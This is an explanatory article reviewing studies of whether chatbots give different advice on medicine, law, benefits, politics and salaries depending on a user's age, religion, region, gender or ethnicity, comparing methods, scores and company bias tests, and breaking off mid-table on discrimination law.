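# Testing whether chatbots answer differently by a user's age, religion and region

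## What it means for a chatbot to answer by who is asking

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. That text includes the latest question, usually the earlier part of the chat, and sometimes stored notes about the user, and any of this can change the answer. Researchers study whether answers change with the user's age, religion, gender, ethnicity or the part of the world they come from.

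Suppose two people tell a chatbot, in identical words, that they have had a headache for two days and ask whether they should go to the doctor, yes or no. The chatbot says yes to the one who has spent the chat so far talking about her dog, and no to the one who has been getting help with a short story.

The two people are invented, but models do show this pattern. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) put real chats before fixed questions and found that models recommended medical attention more often after chats about pets and less often after requests for creative writing. They have no intuitive explanation for the effect of pets. In the subjects with yes/no questions, the share of questions that a model answered a given way differed by up to 50 percentage points depending on the preceding chat.

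The model may have responded only to the dog, and nothing in this case shows that it inferred who either person was. But people in different places talk about different things. Many of the chats came from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations between people and language models that includes participants' self-reported age, religion, birthplace and other details. In PRISM, users in Europe and the Americas brought up animals and pets more often than others did, and the models also told those users to seek care more often. Conversation topic is a proxy here. It differs between groups, so it produces a group difference in the responses without the model identifying anyone's group.

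### Bias towards the user and bias about someone else

Most discussion of biased AI concerns bias against the people a model is asked to judge, rather than the person using it. For example, a recruiter asks a model to rank a stack of CVs, and it marks down applicants with certain names. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025), the Oxford study that much later work builds on, cites a courtroom example in which models were given tweets by a criminal defendant and tended to propose harsher sentences for speakers of African American English than for speakers of standard American English.

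*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) is an OpenAI study that swapped users' names. It uses "third-person" fairness for the treatment of people such as the applicant and the defendant, and "first-person" fairness for the treatment of the user. First-person bias is an unjustified difference in how a model treats the person asking, such as when the applicant herself asks what salary to request and the figure depends on her religion. One chat can involve both kinds of fairness. In the paper's example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, and the result affects both of them.

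A good score on one kind of test is weak evidence about the other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) argue that a model could pass every third-person test, for instance by never recommending against a Black applicant, and still give worse medical advice or more hedged career guidance to users whose messages suggest low status. They base this on what the tests measure and did not run both kinds on the same prompts. The argument is still hard to dispute, because a test that never varies the user cannot detect a difference between users.

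A doctor may well treat the same symptom differently in a patient of 20 and a patient of 75, and a chatbot that does so too is not biased, because the difference is justified. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, reserve "bias" for group differences on questions where demographics should not affect the answer. Kearney and colleagues had a medical doctor check their symptom questions for this reason.

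### Age, religion and region as axes

An axis is a user characteristic, such as age, on which researchers compare answers. Researchers can treat age as a number, which lets them look for a gradual trend, or divide it into bands. Kearney and colleagues used six bands, from 18–24 up to 65 and over. In one experiment, Neplenbroek and colleagues used a broad band of 18–34. A 20-year-old and a 30-year-old belong to different groups in the first scheme but the same group in the second, so a finding of "no age effect" can depend on where the bands begin and end.

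Religion is harder to classify because small changes in a question's wording can move people between categories. The UK Government Statistical Service's *Religion harmonised standard* (2020) separates affiliation, practice and belief. When asked "What is your religion?", some people who never practise still name one, for example because they were baptised as children. "What religion, religious denomination or body do you belong to?" suggests active membership, so people with a loose attachment may leave it blank or answer differently. The same person could be recorded as Christian on one form and as having no religion on the other. This matters for bias tests such as that of Kearney and colleagues, which compared each religious group with people of no affiliation. A different question could move people from one side of that comparison to the other. The test's named religious groups were Christian,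 Jewish and Muslim, with no separate categories for Hindus, Buddhists or Sikhs.

Region can mean at least three things. Region of origin is where a user was born or comes from, and region of residence is where the user lives now. These differ for someone who moved from Kenya to Germany, so they need separate tests. Kearney and colleagues tested them separately, but only at the level of continents. Region can also mean a place within a country, such as Texas or the north of England. Tests at this level need care with legal questions, because the law that applies to an American can depend on their state, and then a different answer is correct.

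Region also gets mixed up with three neighbouring characteristics:

- **Ethnicity.** A Black user born in Lagos and a Black user born in Paris may tick the same ethnic group, but their regions of birth differ. In PRISM the two characteristics nearly coincide: most Black participants come from Africa, and most participants from Africa are Black. Kearney and colleagues therefore did not try to separate the two when they tested region of birth.
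- **Nationality.** ONS's *How we measure international migration*, a guide from the UK's Office for National Statistics, gives the example of Lucy, a British national born in Cyprus while both parents were working there with the armed forces. Another example, Imran, was born in Pakistan, has lived in the UK for most of their life, holds only a Pakistani passport, and answers "British" when a survey asks for their nationality. Some people have several nationalities: ONS counted 1.26 million residents of England and Wales with more than one passport in 2021.
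- **Language.** Besides PRISM, Neplenbroek and colleagues used some 26,500 English conversations, about half from participants in India and half from participants in the United States. All of them wrote in English, so the language alone would not tell a model which country a user was in.

### How a comparison works

A cue is anything that tells the model something about the user. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, attached cues to a question about unexplained weight loss: a first name in a stored memory, a rewording in African American English, an earlier chat about converting a Cadillac to electric power, and a plain statement of race and gender. The earlier chat is an example of conversation history, the previous turns that researchers place before the test question to give the model a sample of how a real user writes and what they discuss.

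Two prompts that are identical except for the cue make a counterfactual pair. If "I am 25" and "I am 70" are each followed by the same headache question, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the stated age. Using two real conversation histories is more realistic but much less controlled. The final question is still the same word for word, but the histories differ in topic, length, spelling and mood as well as in the writer's age, and the researcher can't tell from the answers alone which of these mattered. Kearney and colleagues put every PRISM conversation in front of every question in their Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark, a set of first-person questions on medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries. Later studies have reused the benchmark.

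Six age bands give fifteen possible pairs, so researchers usually choose a reference group and compare every other group with it. Kearney and colleagues chose users aged 18 to 24, users with no religious affiliation, and Europeans, partly because these groups were common in the data. The study measured only whether answers were consistent across groups, so the answers given to the reference groups are not necessarily correct.

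A chatbot may respond differently to the same prompt and user name on two runs, as Eloundou and colleagues note. If the headache question is asked twenty times, the model might say yes eleven times, and in another twenty runs it might say yes thirteen times. The noise floor is how much answers vary when nothing relevant about the user has changed, and a difference between groups is meaningful only if it is larger than the noise floor. Researchers can turn off the randomness between runs, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did, but two members of the same group will still get different answers because they have had different chats.

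Researchers usually test for statistical significance to check whether a difference could be noise. At the common threshold, p < 0.05, a difference is significant if one at least that large would appear less than one time in twenty if the user's group had no effect. Significance doesn't measure size, and with thousands of conversations to compare, even a small difference can be significant. Kearney and colleagues found significant salary differences between groups, but the largest averaged just over $400, less than half a percent of a $100,000 salary.

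### Sensitive but not biased

Kearney and colleagues report two scores, and most of the confusion about their results comes from treating them as one. The sensitivity score is the share of test questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between a group and the reference group, in any direction. The bias score measures whether answers shift in one consistent direction for a group across all the questions in a domain, such as medicine. Researchers must first define that direction. For medical questions, it is whether the model advises seeking care, so a yes to "should I go to the doctor?" and a no to "should I treat myself at home?" count as the same advice.

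Here is an invented example with four questions. The figures are the share of chats in which the model advises seeing a doctor.

| Symptom | Users aged 18–24 (reference group) | Users aged 65 and over | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache for two days | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| Sore throat for a day | 60% | 40% | −20 |
| Poor sleep for several days | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Back pain for a week | 45% | 30% | −15 |
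| Average | 43.75% | 43.75% | 0 |

If there are enough chats for each of the four differences to be significant, the sensitivity score is four out of four, or 100%. The bias score is zero because the model sends older users to the doctor more often for two symptoms and less often for the other two, by the same amounts.

The reverse can also happen, with a low sensitivity score but a clear bias. If older users are two percentage points less likely to be told to see a doctor on each of a hundred questions, no single gap is large enough to stand out from the noise, so the sensitivity score is close to zero. It won't be exactly zero, because at a threshold of one in twenty, about five questions in a hundred pass by luck even when the group makes no difference. Pooling the questions can still reveal a clear bias, because the small shifts are all in the same direction.

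Real results can look like the table. Kearney and colleagues tested two models on legal questions and found that Llama3's answers varied with the user's ethnicity, but not consistently for or against any group. The other model, Qwen3, gave legally favourable answers more often to Black users than to White users, and less often to users of mixed ethnicity than to White users.

A model with a bias score of zero can still be harmful. In the table, the model is less likely to tell a 70-year-old with a sore throat to see a doctor than a 20-year-old with the same symptom. For headaches it is more likely to send the 70-year-old, but that doesn't help the one with the sore throat. The bias score shows whether such differences add up to a disadvantage for one group.

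### Why this matters in use

People ask chatbots about their health, their legal rights and their pay, and some institutions now have people go through a chatbot to reach a service. Kearney and colleagues note that public and private mental health services have begun using chatbots to help triage patients, or decide who gets help first. A user sees only their own answer and can't compare it with what someone else would have received for the same words. Eloundou and colleagues similarly argue that differences in how chatbots answer users with different names could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users, even if the differences are too subtle for any single user to notice.

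Memory gives a chatbot more information about who is asking. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, deployed chatbots adapt to their users mainly by adding text to the prompt, either instructions the user has written or material that a memory system has retrieved and summarised from earlier chats. Abeliuk and colleagues observe that a cue can then affect later answers without the user repeating it. For example, if a user mentions their church in March, that detail may still be in the prompt when they ask about a headache in June.

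## Do age, religion and region change answers more than gender and ethnicity?

The claim that chatbots respond especially strongly to a user's age, religion and region comes from two sentences in the results of Kearney and colleagues. They found both of their models "particularly sensitive" to age, religion, region of birth and region of residence. In some domains, answers for groups defined by these traits changed on at least 50% of the questions. The paper's abstract instead lists race, gender and age. Later studies support the claim most strongly for region and least for age, and in one of them ethnicity ranks with region and religion among the traits that change answers most.

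### Real chats in front of fixed questions

This kind of test needs examples of how different people write to a chatbot and reliable information about those people. Kearney and colleagues took both from PRISM. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. The participants first filled in a survey about themselves. They described their religion and ethnicity in their own words, and the researchers sorted these descriptions into categories.

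Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 chatted with language models. The researchers asked each of them to have six conversations: two on any subject, two on a subject related to their values, and two on a subject people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant continued with the one whose answer they rated highest.

These conversations are short, averaging 3.4 turns, and about 60% of them are on values or controversies. Kearney and colleagues would have preferred to use only the conversations with no set subject, but there were too few. The mix of subjects could affect the ranking, because people who have been discussing their values have probably revealed more about their religion than people asking for a recipe. PRISM may therefore make religion look more influential than it is in everyday use.

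The groups in PRISM also vary widely in size. It has 757 men, 718 women and 21 non-binary participants. By religion, 762 participants are non-religious and 487 are Christian, but only 42 are Jewish and 31 are Muslim. By age, 297 are 18 to 24 and 106 are 65 or over.

Some of the continent groups consist mostly of people from one country. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa. Only 79 participants live in Asia, and 61 of those live in Israel, so a result for "Asia" as a region of residence is mostly a result for Israel. Many of the 42 Jewish participants probably live in Israel too, which would mean that the Jewish and Asia groups overlap considerably.

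Region of birth and region of residence are also hard to tell apart in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues tried to recruit people born in the country where they now live, and 88% of participants were. When both regions stand out in the results, that is closer to one finding than two.

The Sociolinguistic Bias Benchmark has 534 questions, so pairing every conversation with every question gave Kearney and colleagues about 4.3 million prompts per model. The questions cover five domains:

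| Domain | Questions | What the user asks | What the bias score tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 102 | Whether to seek care for a symptom that has lasted a given time | Advice to seek care |
| Legal information | 100 | What rights they have, in a named US city | Answers that favour the user over the other party |
| Government benefits | 100 | Whether they qualify for a US benefit, given the relevant facts | Answers that the user qualifies |
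| Politicised facts | 132 | For example, whether school vouchers improve students' performance | Answers that fit a liberal US worldview |
| Salary | 100 | What starting salary to ask for, given the job, place, education and experience | The dollar figure |

For the medical and legal questions, the researchers chose wordings that left the model unsure. They combined each symptom with several durations and four kinds of question, such as whether to see a doctor or treat the problem at home, and kept the combination on which the model was most uncertain. They chose the city in each legal question the same way. An earlier chat can easily change a borderline answer, so the sensitivity scores in these two domains are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. But the questions were the same for every group, so this choice shouldn't favour one axis over another.

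### From answers to scores

The two models were Meta's Llama 3, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and Alibaba's Qwen3, with 32 billion. A language model produces each word by first calculating a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Kearney and colleagues used these probabilities instead of collecting a single yes or no. They added up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "YES", did the same for "No", and scaled the two totals to sum to 100%. For example, if the model gives 57% to the forms of yes and 41% to the forms of no, the scaled figure for yes is 57/98, or about 58%.

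This method picks up very small changes. A shift from 58% to 61% in the probability of a yes counts as a difference, even though most users would get a yes in both cases. Salary questions have no such probability, so the researchers had the model produce one figure with randomness turned off.

To calculate the sensitivity score, they fitted a separate regression for every question and every axis. For a yes/no question it has roughly this form:

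log-odds of yes = baseline + user's group + controls + individual user + earlier chatbot

The log-odds of a probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The group term is the difference between, say, Muslim users and users with no religious affiliation. The user term accounts for likely similarities among the roughly six conversations each participant contributed. The last term accounts for differences between the 21 chatbots that PRISM's participants had talked to. The researchers counted a question as sensitive for a group if the group term was significant at the 5% level. When a model gave nearly the same answer regardless of the preceding chat, the regression often failed, and the researchers counted the question as not sensitive.

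The bias score comes from one regression for the whole domain. The regression's outcome variable is the property in the last column of the table above, such as advice to seek care.

The controls differ between characteristics, which matters for any ranking. All the regressions control for the type of conversation. The one for age also controls for gender and ethnicity, the one for ethnicity controls for age and gender, and those for region control for age and gender but not ethnicity. The one for religion controls for no other user characteristic. If Christians in PRISM are older than non-religious users, or more often from certain regions, part of the score for religion reflects age or region, which gives religion an advantage over age and gender in the comparison.

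### A ranking by degree

Both models also often answered Black users differently from White users and women differently from men, in some domains on over 50% of the questions. Llama 3 answered Black and White users differently on slightly under half of the medical questions. For non-binary users, answers differed on around 10–20% of questions across the five domains, though PRISM has so few non-binary participants that only a large difference would reach significance.

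So the 50% mark does not separate age, religion and region from gender and ethnicity. Kearney and colleagues show the scores for each axis in bar charts, without a table of values, and don't test whether one axis exceeds another. Their word "particularly" expresses a difference of degree, which they don't quantify. Their statistical comparison of sensitivity is between the two models. Llama 3 was more sensitive to users' identities on medical questions, and Qwen3 was much more sensitive on political and benefits questions.

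The axes also differ in how many groups they have. Age has five bands to compare with the youngest, while gender has only two groups to compare with men (women and non-binary people), not counting those who preferred not to say. An axis with more groups has more chances for one of them to reach 50%. The score also depends on how many people are in each group, so it is a poor measure for ranking axes.

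The paper's text describes a consistent shift for age but for none of the other three axes, including religion and region. Older users were less often advised to see a doctor, more often given conservative answers, and recommended lower salaries.

The shifts behind these scores are small. For yes/no questions, the charts of gender and ethnicity bias scores extend only to about 0.1 in log-odds. Near a probability of 50%, a shift of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. A model can therefore be sensitive to a user's ethnicity on half the questions in a domain while its overall advice to that ethnic group hardly changes.

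### Different models, but mostly the same people

Neplenbroek and colleagues largely repeated the test in 2026 with three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. All three are smaller than the two Oxford models, and only Qwen3.6 is newer than both. The researchers used 50 randomly chosen questions from each domain and recorded the answer the model actually gave. For each participant, they averaged the model's answers within each domain, then tested whether the averages differed between groups.

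This averaging cancels out opposite shifts on different questions, so the results are closer to the Oxford bias score than to the sensitivity score. The reproduction can show which axes have an overall shift and how large it is, but it can't confirm or refute the finding that answers changed on half the questions.

Answers differed most by region of birth, region of residence, religion and ethnicity, and least by political leaning and education. Age and gender were in neither list. This supports the Oxford ranking on religion and region but not on age. It also puts ethnicity in the top group, which is not surprising because ethnicity and region overlap so much in PRISM that a difference by region will partly show up as a difference by ethnicity. The researchers tested each characteristic without controlling for the others, so the results for religion could also partly reflect region.

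The *Community Alignment Dataset*, which contains chats by 1,220 people in India and the United States, might have settled some of this, but Neplenbroek and colleagues list no religion or region among the characteristics they took from it. Their findings on religion and region come entirely from PRISM. Kearney and colleagues tested different models but used the same people and conversations, so a different sample of people could produce a different order.

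PRISM may also make group differences look more common than they are. On the characteristics that both datasets record, 48.3% of the tests on PRISM showed a significant difference, compared with 28.3% on the other dataset. One likely reason is that about three quarters of the chats in the second dataset began with a ready-made opening message. This gave users less freedom to choose a topic, and topic predicted the models' advice better than any demographic characteristic did. If the ranking pools the two datasets, the second one lowers the results for age, gender and ethnicity but not for religion and region.

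Overall, 108 of the 240 tests were significant. Each domain had 48 tests. Salary, political and benefits questions had 25 significant results each, legal questions had 18 and medical questions had 15. But the differences were small:

| | Average significant difference | Largest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | $360 | $571 |
| Benefits | 2.5 percentage points | 4.9 percentage points |
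| Legal | 0.75 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |

The figures for medical and political questions lie between those for legal questions and benefits. Each figure is the gap between the two groups furthest apart on an axis, so most pairs of groups differ by less. The largest gap for yes/no questions is 4.9 points, or about two and a half answers out of 50. The largest salary gap between groups is close to the Oxford figure of just over $400, despite the different models and method, while individual chats could change the recommended salary by up to $20,000. In both studies, a real user's group had a small effect on average advice, whichever axis had the largest effect.

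### When the model is told who the user is

In both of these studies, the model could learn about the user only from an ordinary chat. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with more direct ones, using six cues. Four gave a name or stated a fact such as the user's age, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts. The other two were a real chat from PRISM and a chat written by a language model in the role of such a user.

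The researchers tested age, gender and race or ethnicity on seven models, including two sizes of Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They used the five domains of the Oxford benchmark and added three tasks: judging whether medical claims were true, deciding who was at fault in disputes posted on Reddit, and writing texts on political issues. The eight tasks and six cues gave 48 combinations for each of the three attributes.

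Age, gender and race each had 15 significant results out of 48, give or take three. By this measure, age affects answers no more than gender and race, the two traits that most tests cover. The study did not include religion or region, so it can't show whether they affect answers more.

The count is limited as evidence about real chats. It combines cues with very different effects. A plain statement in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 combinations of task and axis, a real chat in 9, and a name in the system prompt in only 1. Axes with similar totals could therefore still differ for one of the cues. Weeber and colleagues also used only five real conversations per group, compared with thousands in the Oxford study, so a significant difference between age groups may come from what those particular people happened to talk about.

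A count of significant results also leaves out their size. When users stated their age, recommended salaries differed by up to $5,000 between age groups, several times the largest gap that Neplenbroek and colleagues found with real chats. How much a demographic axis matters can depend heavily on the cue that signals it. *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity* (2026) examines this problem for race and gender.

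Plain statements also let researchers test groups that are rare in datasets such as PRISM, which has only five Hindu and four Sikh participants. In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) used such statements to test economic advice in India. They compared caste, religion, regional identity, gender, disability, and whether someone comes from a city or a village, but not age.

Nair and colleagues gave 39,150 prompts to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. Most of the prompts begin with a phrase that identifies the user's group, followed by a fixed description and a question. For instance, a computer science graduate gives their university and grades and asks what salary to expect. Other users ask what pay rise to expect, what counter-offer to make, or what price to charge as a freelancer. The prompts are in English and Hinglish,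 a mixture of Hindi and English common online.

The gap between the answers to two otherwise identical prompts is the difference between the two figures divided by their average. If the model suggests 900,000 rupees for one user and 1,100,000 for another, the gap is 200,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 20%. Across all models and axes, the average gap was 20.2%.

For most models, the largest gap was between urban and rural users, and disability was usually among the next largest. The table below averages the results of the nine models. Its last column uses Kendall's W, which measures how consistently the groups rank in the same order from one prompt to the next. It is 1 if the order is always the same and close to 0 if there is no stable order.

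| Axis | Groups | Average gap, English | Average gap, Hinglish | Consistency of order, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban–rural location | 5 | 22.0% | 22.6% | 0.33 |
| Disability | 11 | 20.7% | 22.9% | 0.23 |
| Gender | 5 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 0.15 |
| Religion | 12 | 20.1% | 19.8% | 0.15 |
| Regional identity | 30 | 20.0% | 20.5% | 0.18 |
| Caste | 24 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 0.17 |

Religion and regional identity do not clearly change answers more than gender does here. Religion produced a larger gap than gender in four of the nine models in English and in two of the nine in Hinglish. For many models, the difference is too small to be meaningful. The gap depends much more on the model than on the trait tested, with averages ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B.

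The order of the axes can change with the language, even within one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of 17.2% for religion and 15.7% for gender in English, but 8.1% for religion and 13.6% for gender in Hinglish.

A gap of 20% isn't necessarily more serious than the differences of a few hundred dollars in the PRISM tests, because the two measures are not comparable. Nair and colleagues ignore the direction of each difference, so a model that favours Hindus in one prompt and Muslims in the next gets two large gaps that do not cancel out. Their measure also includes any change in the answer that comes from different wording alone, and it doesn't subtract a noise floor. The low consistency figures for religion and gender suggest that much of the gap for both is unstable. Rephrasing the question also often changed which groups came out ahead.

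The urban–rural result is more consistent, but it isn't purely about the user. In 3,132 prompts, the same freelancer asks for advice and the customer's identity changes. Models frequently suggested charging a customer from a major city more than one from a village, which some people would consider ordinary pricing. The other prompts do vary the user, so this pricing difference may not explain the whole gap.

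### What remains of the ranking

| Study | Axes compared | Cue | Models | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney and colleagues | Age, religion, region of birth, region of residence, gender, ethnicity, education, employment | Real chats from PRISM | Llama 3 70B, Qwen3 32B | Age, religion and both region axes "particularly" influential; gender and ethnicity also above 50% in some domains |
| Neplenbroek and colleagues | The same axes and several others, including political leaning | Real chats from PRISM and, for five axes, a second dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3.6 27B | Both region axes, religion and ethnicity highest; political leaning and education lowest |
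| Weeber and colleagues | Age, gender, race or ethnicity | Names, plain statements, real chats and generated chats | Seven, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o mini | About equal |
| Nair and colleagues | Caste, religion, regional identity, gender, disability, urban–rural location | Plain statements | Nine, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 | Urban–rural location highest for most models, disability usually next; the other four close together |

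Region is the best-supported part of the original claim. It had one of the strongest effects on answers in both studies that tested it with PRISM chats, which covered five models between them. The Indian results fit this if region means living in a city or a village, but not if it means regional identity. Religion also stood out in two PRISM studies, but neither separated its effect from that of region, and in India it had no more influence than gender.

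The claim about age has not held up so far. Age was not among the leading axes when Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the test, and Weeber and colleagues found it level with gender and race. There is also no good evidence that age, religion or region matters more than ethnicity, which was in the top group in the repeated test. The evidence that religion and region matter more than gender is somewhat better, but it depends on the conversations of the same 1,396 people.

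## Why most tests cover gender and race

The evidence on religion and region rests on so few people partly because few researchers test for either. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published over ten years at four major research venues. Four in five dealt with gender, and 58 dealt only with gender. An earlier review of 273 papers, *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023), also found that gender was by far the most studied.

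| Axis | Ghosh and Wilson: papers, out of 189 | Gupta and colleagues: entries, out of 239 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 151 (79.9%) | 114 (47.7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 (30.2%) | 60 (25.1%) |
| Age | 39 (20.6%) | 9 (3.8%) |
| Religion | 36 (19.1%) | No entry |
| Nationality | 25 (13.2%) | 18 (7.5%) |

The two columns are not directly comparable. Ghosh and Wilson counted a paper under every axis it covered, so their percentages add up to more than 100. Gupta and colleagues had more papers than entries in their table of bias types, which suggests that they usually recorded only a paper's main subject. A paper on gender that also looked at age would then count towards age in the first column but perhaps not in the second. That may explain much of the gap between 20.6% and 3.8%, so the figures are weak evidence that interest in age has grown.

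Both reviews also include many papers that have nothing to do with users. Of the papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 37 are about the link between gender and occupation, such as whether a model assumes that a doctor is a man. A typical test hides the first word of "[blank] is a programmer" and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she". Neither review counts first-person tests separately, but there must be far fewer of them than these totals suggest. Neither has a category for where the user was born or lives. The closest is nationality, but a paper on nationality bias may be about how a model describes Nigerians rather than how it answers them.

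Even the work on gender is narrow, since 138 of the 151 papers covered only men and women. Of those 138, 114 acknowledged this as a limitation.

### Data, names and habit

According to Ghosh and Wilson, researchers most often say they chose gender because gender bias is one of the easiest to study, since large datasets with gender labels already exist. They often give the same reason for leaving out non-binary people.

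A lack of data could explain why few tests that use real chats go beyond gender and race, since these tests need a dataset that records the trait. Kearney and colleagues could test religion and region of birth because PRISM includes both. But a researcher who states the trait in the prompt needs no such dataset. "I am Hindu" is as easy to write as "I am a woman", and Nair and colleagues tested twelve religious groups with such statements. A lack of data can't explain why so few others have done the same.

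Names also help explain why most tests cover gender and race. Changing "Ashley" to "Brian" is an easy way to make a counterfactual pair, and US government records show how many girls and boys receive each name. Other American datasets link names to race. A first name is usually a weaker clue to age, and it can't show that someone has moved from Kenya to Germany. Religion is a partial exception. Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which Muslim participants thought their name was one of the main reasons a language model might treat them unfairly. Researchers could therefore use names to test for some religious bias, although many of these names also suggest an ethnicity or a region.

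The use of names goes back to studies of discrimination by people. In an American experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications. Applicants with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal. Researchers who test language models have adopted this method and often compare the same groups.

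Researchers also test gender and race partly out of habit. Tonneau and colleagues say they chose race and gender because these are among the characteristics that bias researchers examine most. They limited their study to the United States so that differences between countries in law, institutions and the economy would not affect the answers. Both choices suited their question of whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. Race also let them use a dialect that linguists have studied closely, African American English, as a cue, and there is no obvious equivalent for people over 65 or for Catholics.

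A study confined to one country can't show how chatbots answer users in other countries. Tonneau and colleagues took their questions from the Oxford benchmark and some of their chats from PRISM, so they had material that Kearney and colleagues had already used to test religion and region. They kept only the chats of Black and White American men and women, so their study added to the research on gender and race, which were already the most studied axes.

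Kearney and colleagues gave gender and ethnicity the most space. Their main results figure shows only these two, and the text discusses them domain by domain. The charts for age, religion and region are in the extended data after the references. Someone who read only the abstract and the main figure would not learn that religion or region had any effect.

### OpenAI's first-person fairness study

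Eloundou and colleagues had access to far more data on real use than most researchers. They collected about 1.1 million English prompts from paying ChatGPT users and sorted them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or giving medical advice. They generated responses to the same prompt for users with different names. For race, they compared Asian, Black and Hispanic names with White names of the same gender.

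The study used only the first message of each chat. A later message can't be replayed fairly, because the user wrote it in reply to what the chatbot had said. If the chatbot answers "Ashley"'s first message differently from "Brian"'s, she might ask a different second question.

The researchers gave ChatGPT the name either through its memory or by writing "My name is Ashley" in its custom instructions, a profile that users write. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats.

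Because there were so many responses to compare, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, do most of the rating. They gave it the prompt and two responses, but not the name that went with each response. It then chose whether giving the first response to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would be.

Some pairs will match a stereotype by chance. One prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get the teaching projects and the man the engineering ones, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The study's measure therefore subtracts one from the other:

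net stereotype rate = share of stereotyped pairs − share of reversed pairs

Here that is 25% − 25% = 0, which is right, because the name had no effect.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% for all six models in a random sample of chats. It was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for writing stories, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the model received the name through memory as when it received it through custom instructions. The study found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race.

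Rates were generally lower for race than for gender. Travel was an exception, partly because a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name. But the results for race are less reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's judgements less closely. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship, the correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

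Eloundou and colleagues list the omission of age among their study's limitations, and note that their information about names is mostly American. They also point out that custom instructions can contain any profile, including one that reveals the user's religion, age or disability, and they published the exact wording so that others could run such tests. Replacing "My name is Ashley" with "I am 70" would be easy. Checking that GPT-4o can recognise a harmful stereotype about older people or Hindus would be harder, because it would require new human ratings for each attribute.

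### What the companies report

At least one of OpenAI's later tests is narrower. Its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, includes a first-person fairness test that compares only male and female names. The user says "Hi, I'm Ashley" or "Hi, I'm Brian", the model greets them, and the user makes a request such as "Write a fairytale".

The test has more than 600 prompts, which OpenAI picked because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI considers them about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the result by ten to estimate everyday bias. OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why race is missing. It may be because OpenAI still uses GPT-4o as the rater and justifies this by its agreement with people, which was strongest for gender. Prompts that brought out gender stereotypes in an older model may also not be a good test of a newer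 one, and there is no reason to expect them to reveal bias by religion or region.

OpenAI's reports do cover age, but as a safety issue. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI included tests for users under 18 for the first time, and measured the model against safety standards specific to teenagers. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), these tests cover self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and age-restricted goods and activities. The model is meant to be more cautious when it knows or predicts that the user is a minor, so a good score means that it treats teenagers differently from adults in the intended way. The tests don't measure whether a 70-year-old gets the same salary advice as a 30-year-old.

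Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts more emphasis on politics. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes political even-handedness as the standard the company uses to train Claude and test it for bias. The goal is for Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. One of Anthropic's system cards lists tests of political even-handedness and election integrity, along with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering.

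That benchmark, which academic researchers published in 2022, does include age, religion and nationality, along with gender, race and several other traits. But its questions are about people in short invented scenes, so it tests third-person bias. In one scene, an Asian man has been caught with heroin and a Black man is there as a drug counsellor, and the model has to say who uses drugs.

### What the law protects

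If researchers followed discrimination law, they would test religion about as often as race. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin together. The table below leaves out sex and race because every law in it prohibits discrimination by both.

| Law | Age | Religion | Origin | Place of residence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
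| US Civil Rights Act, Title VII | Separate law, from age 40 | Yes | National origin | Not named |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Yes | Yes | National origin, as part of race | Not named |
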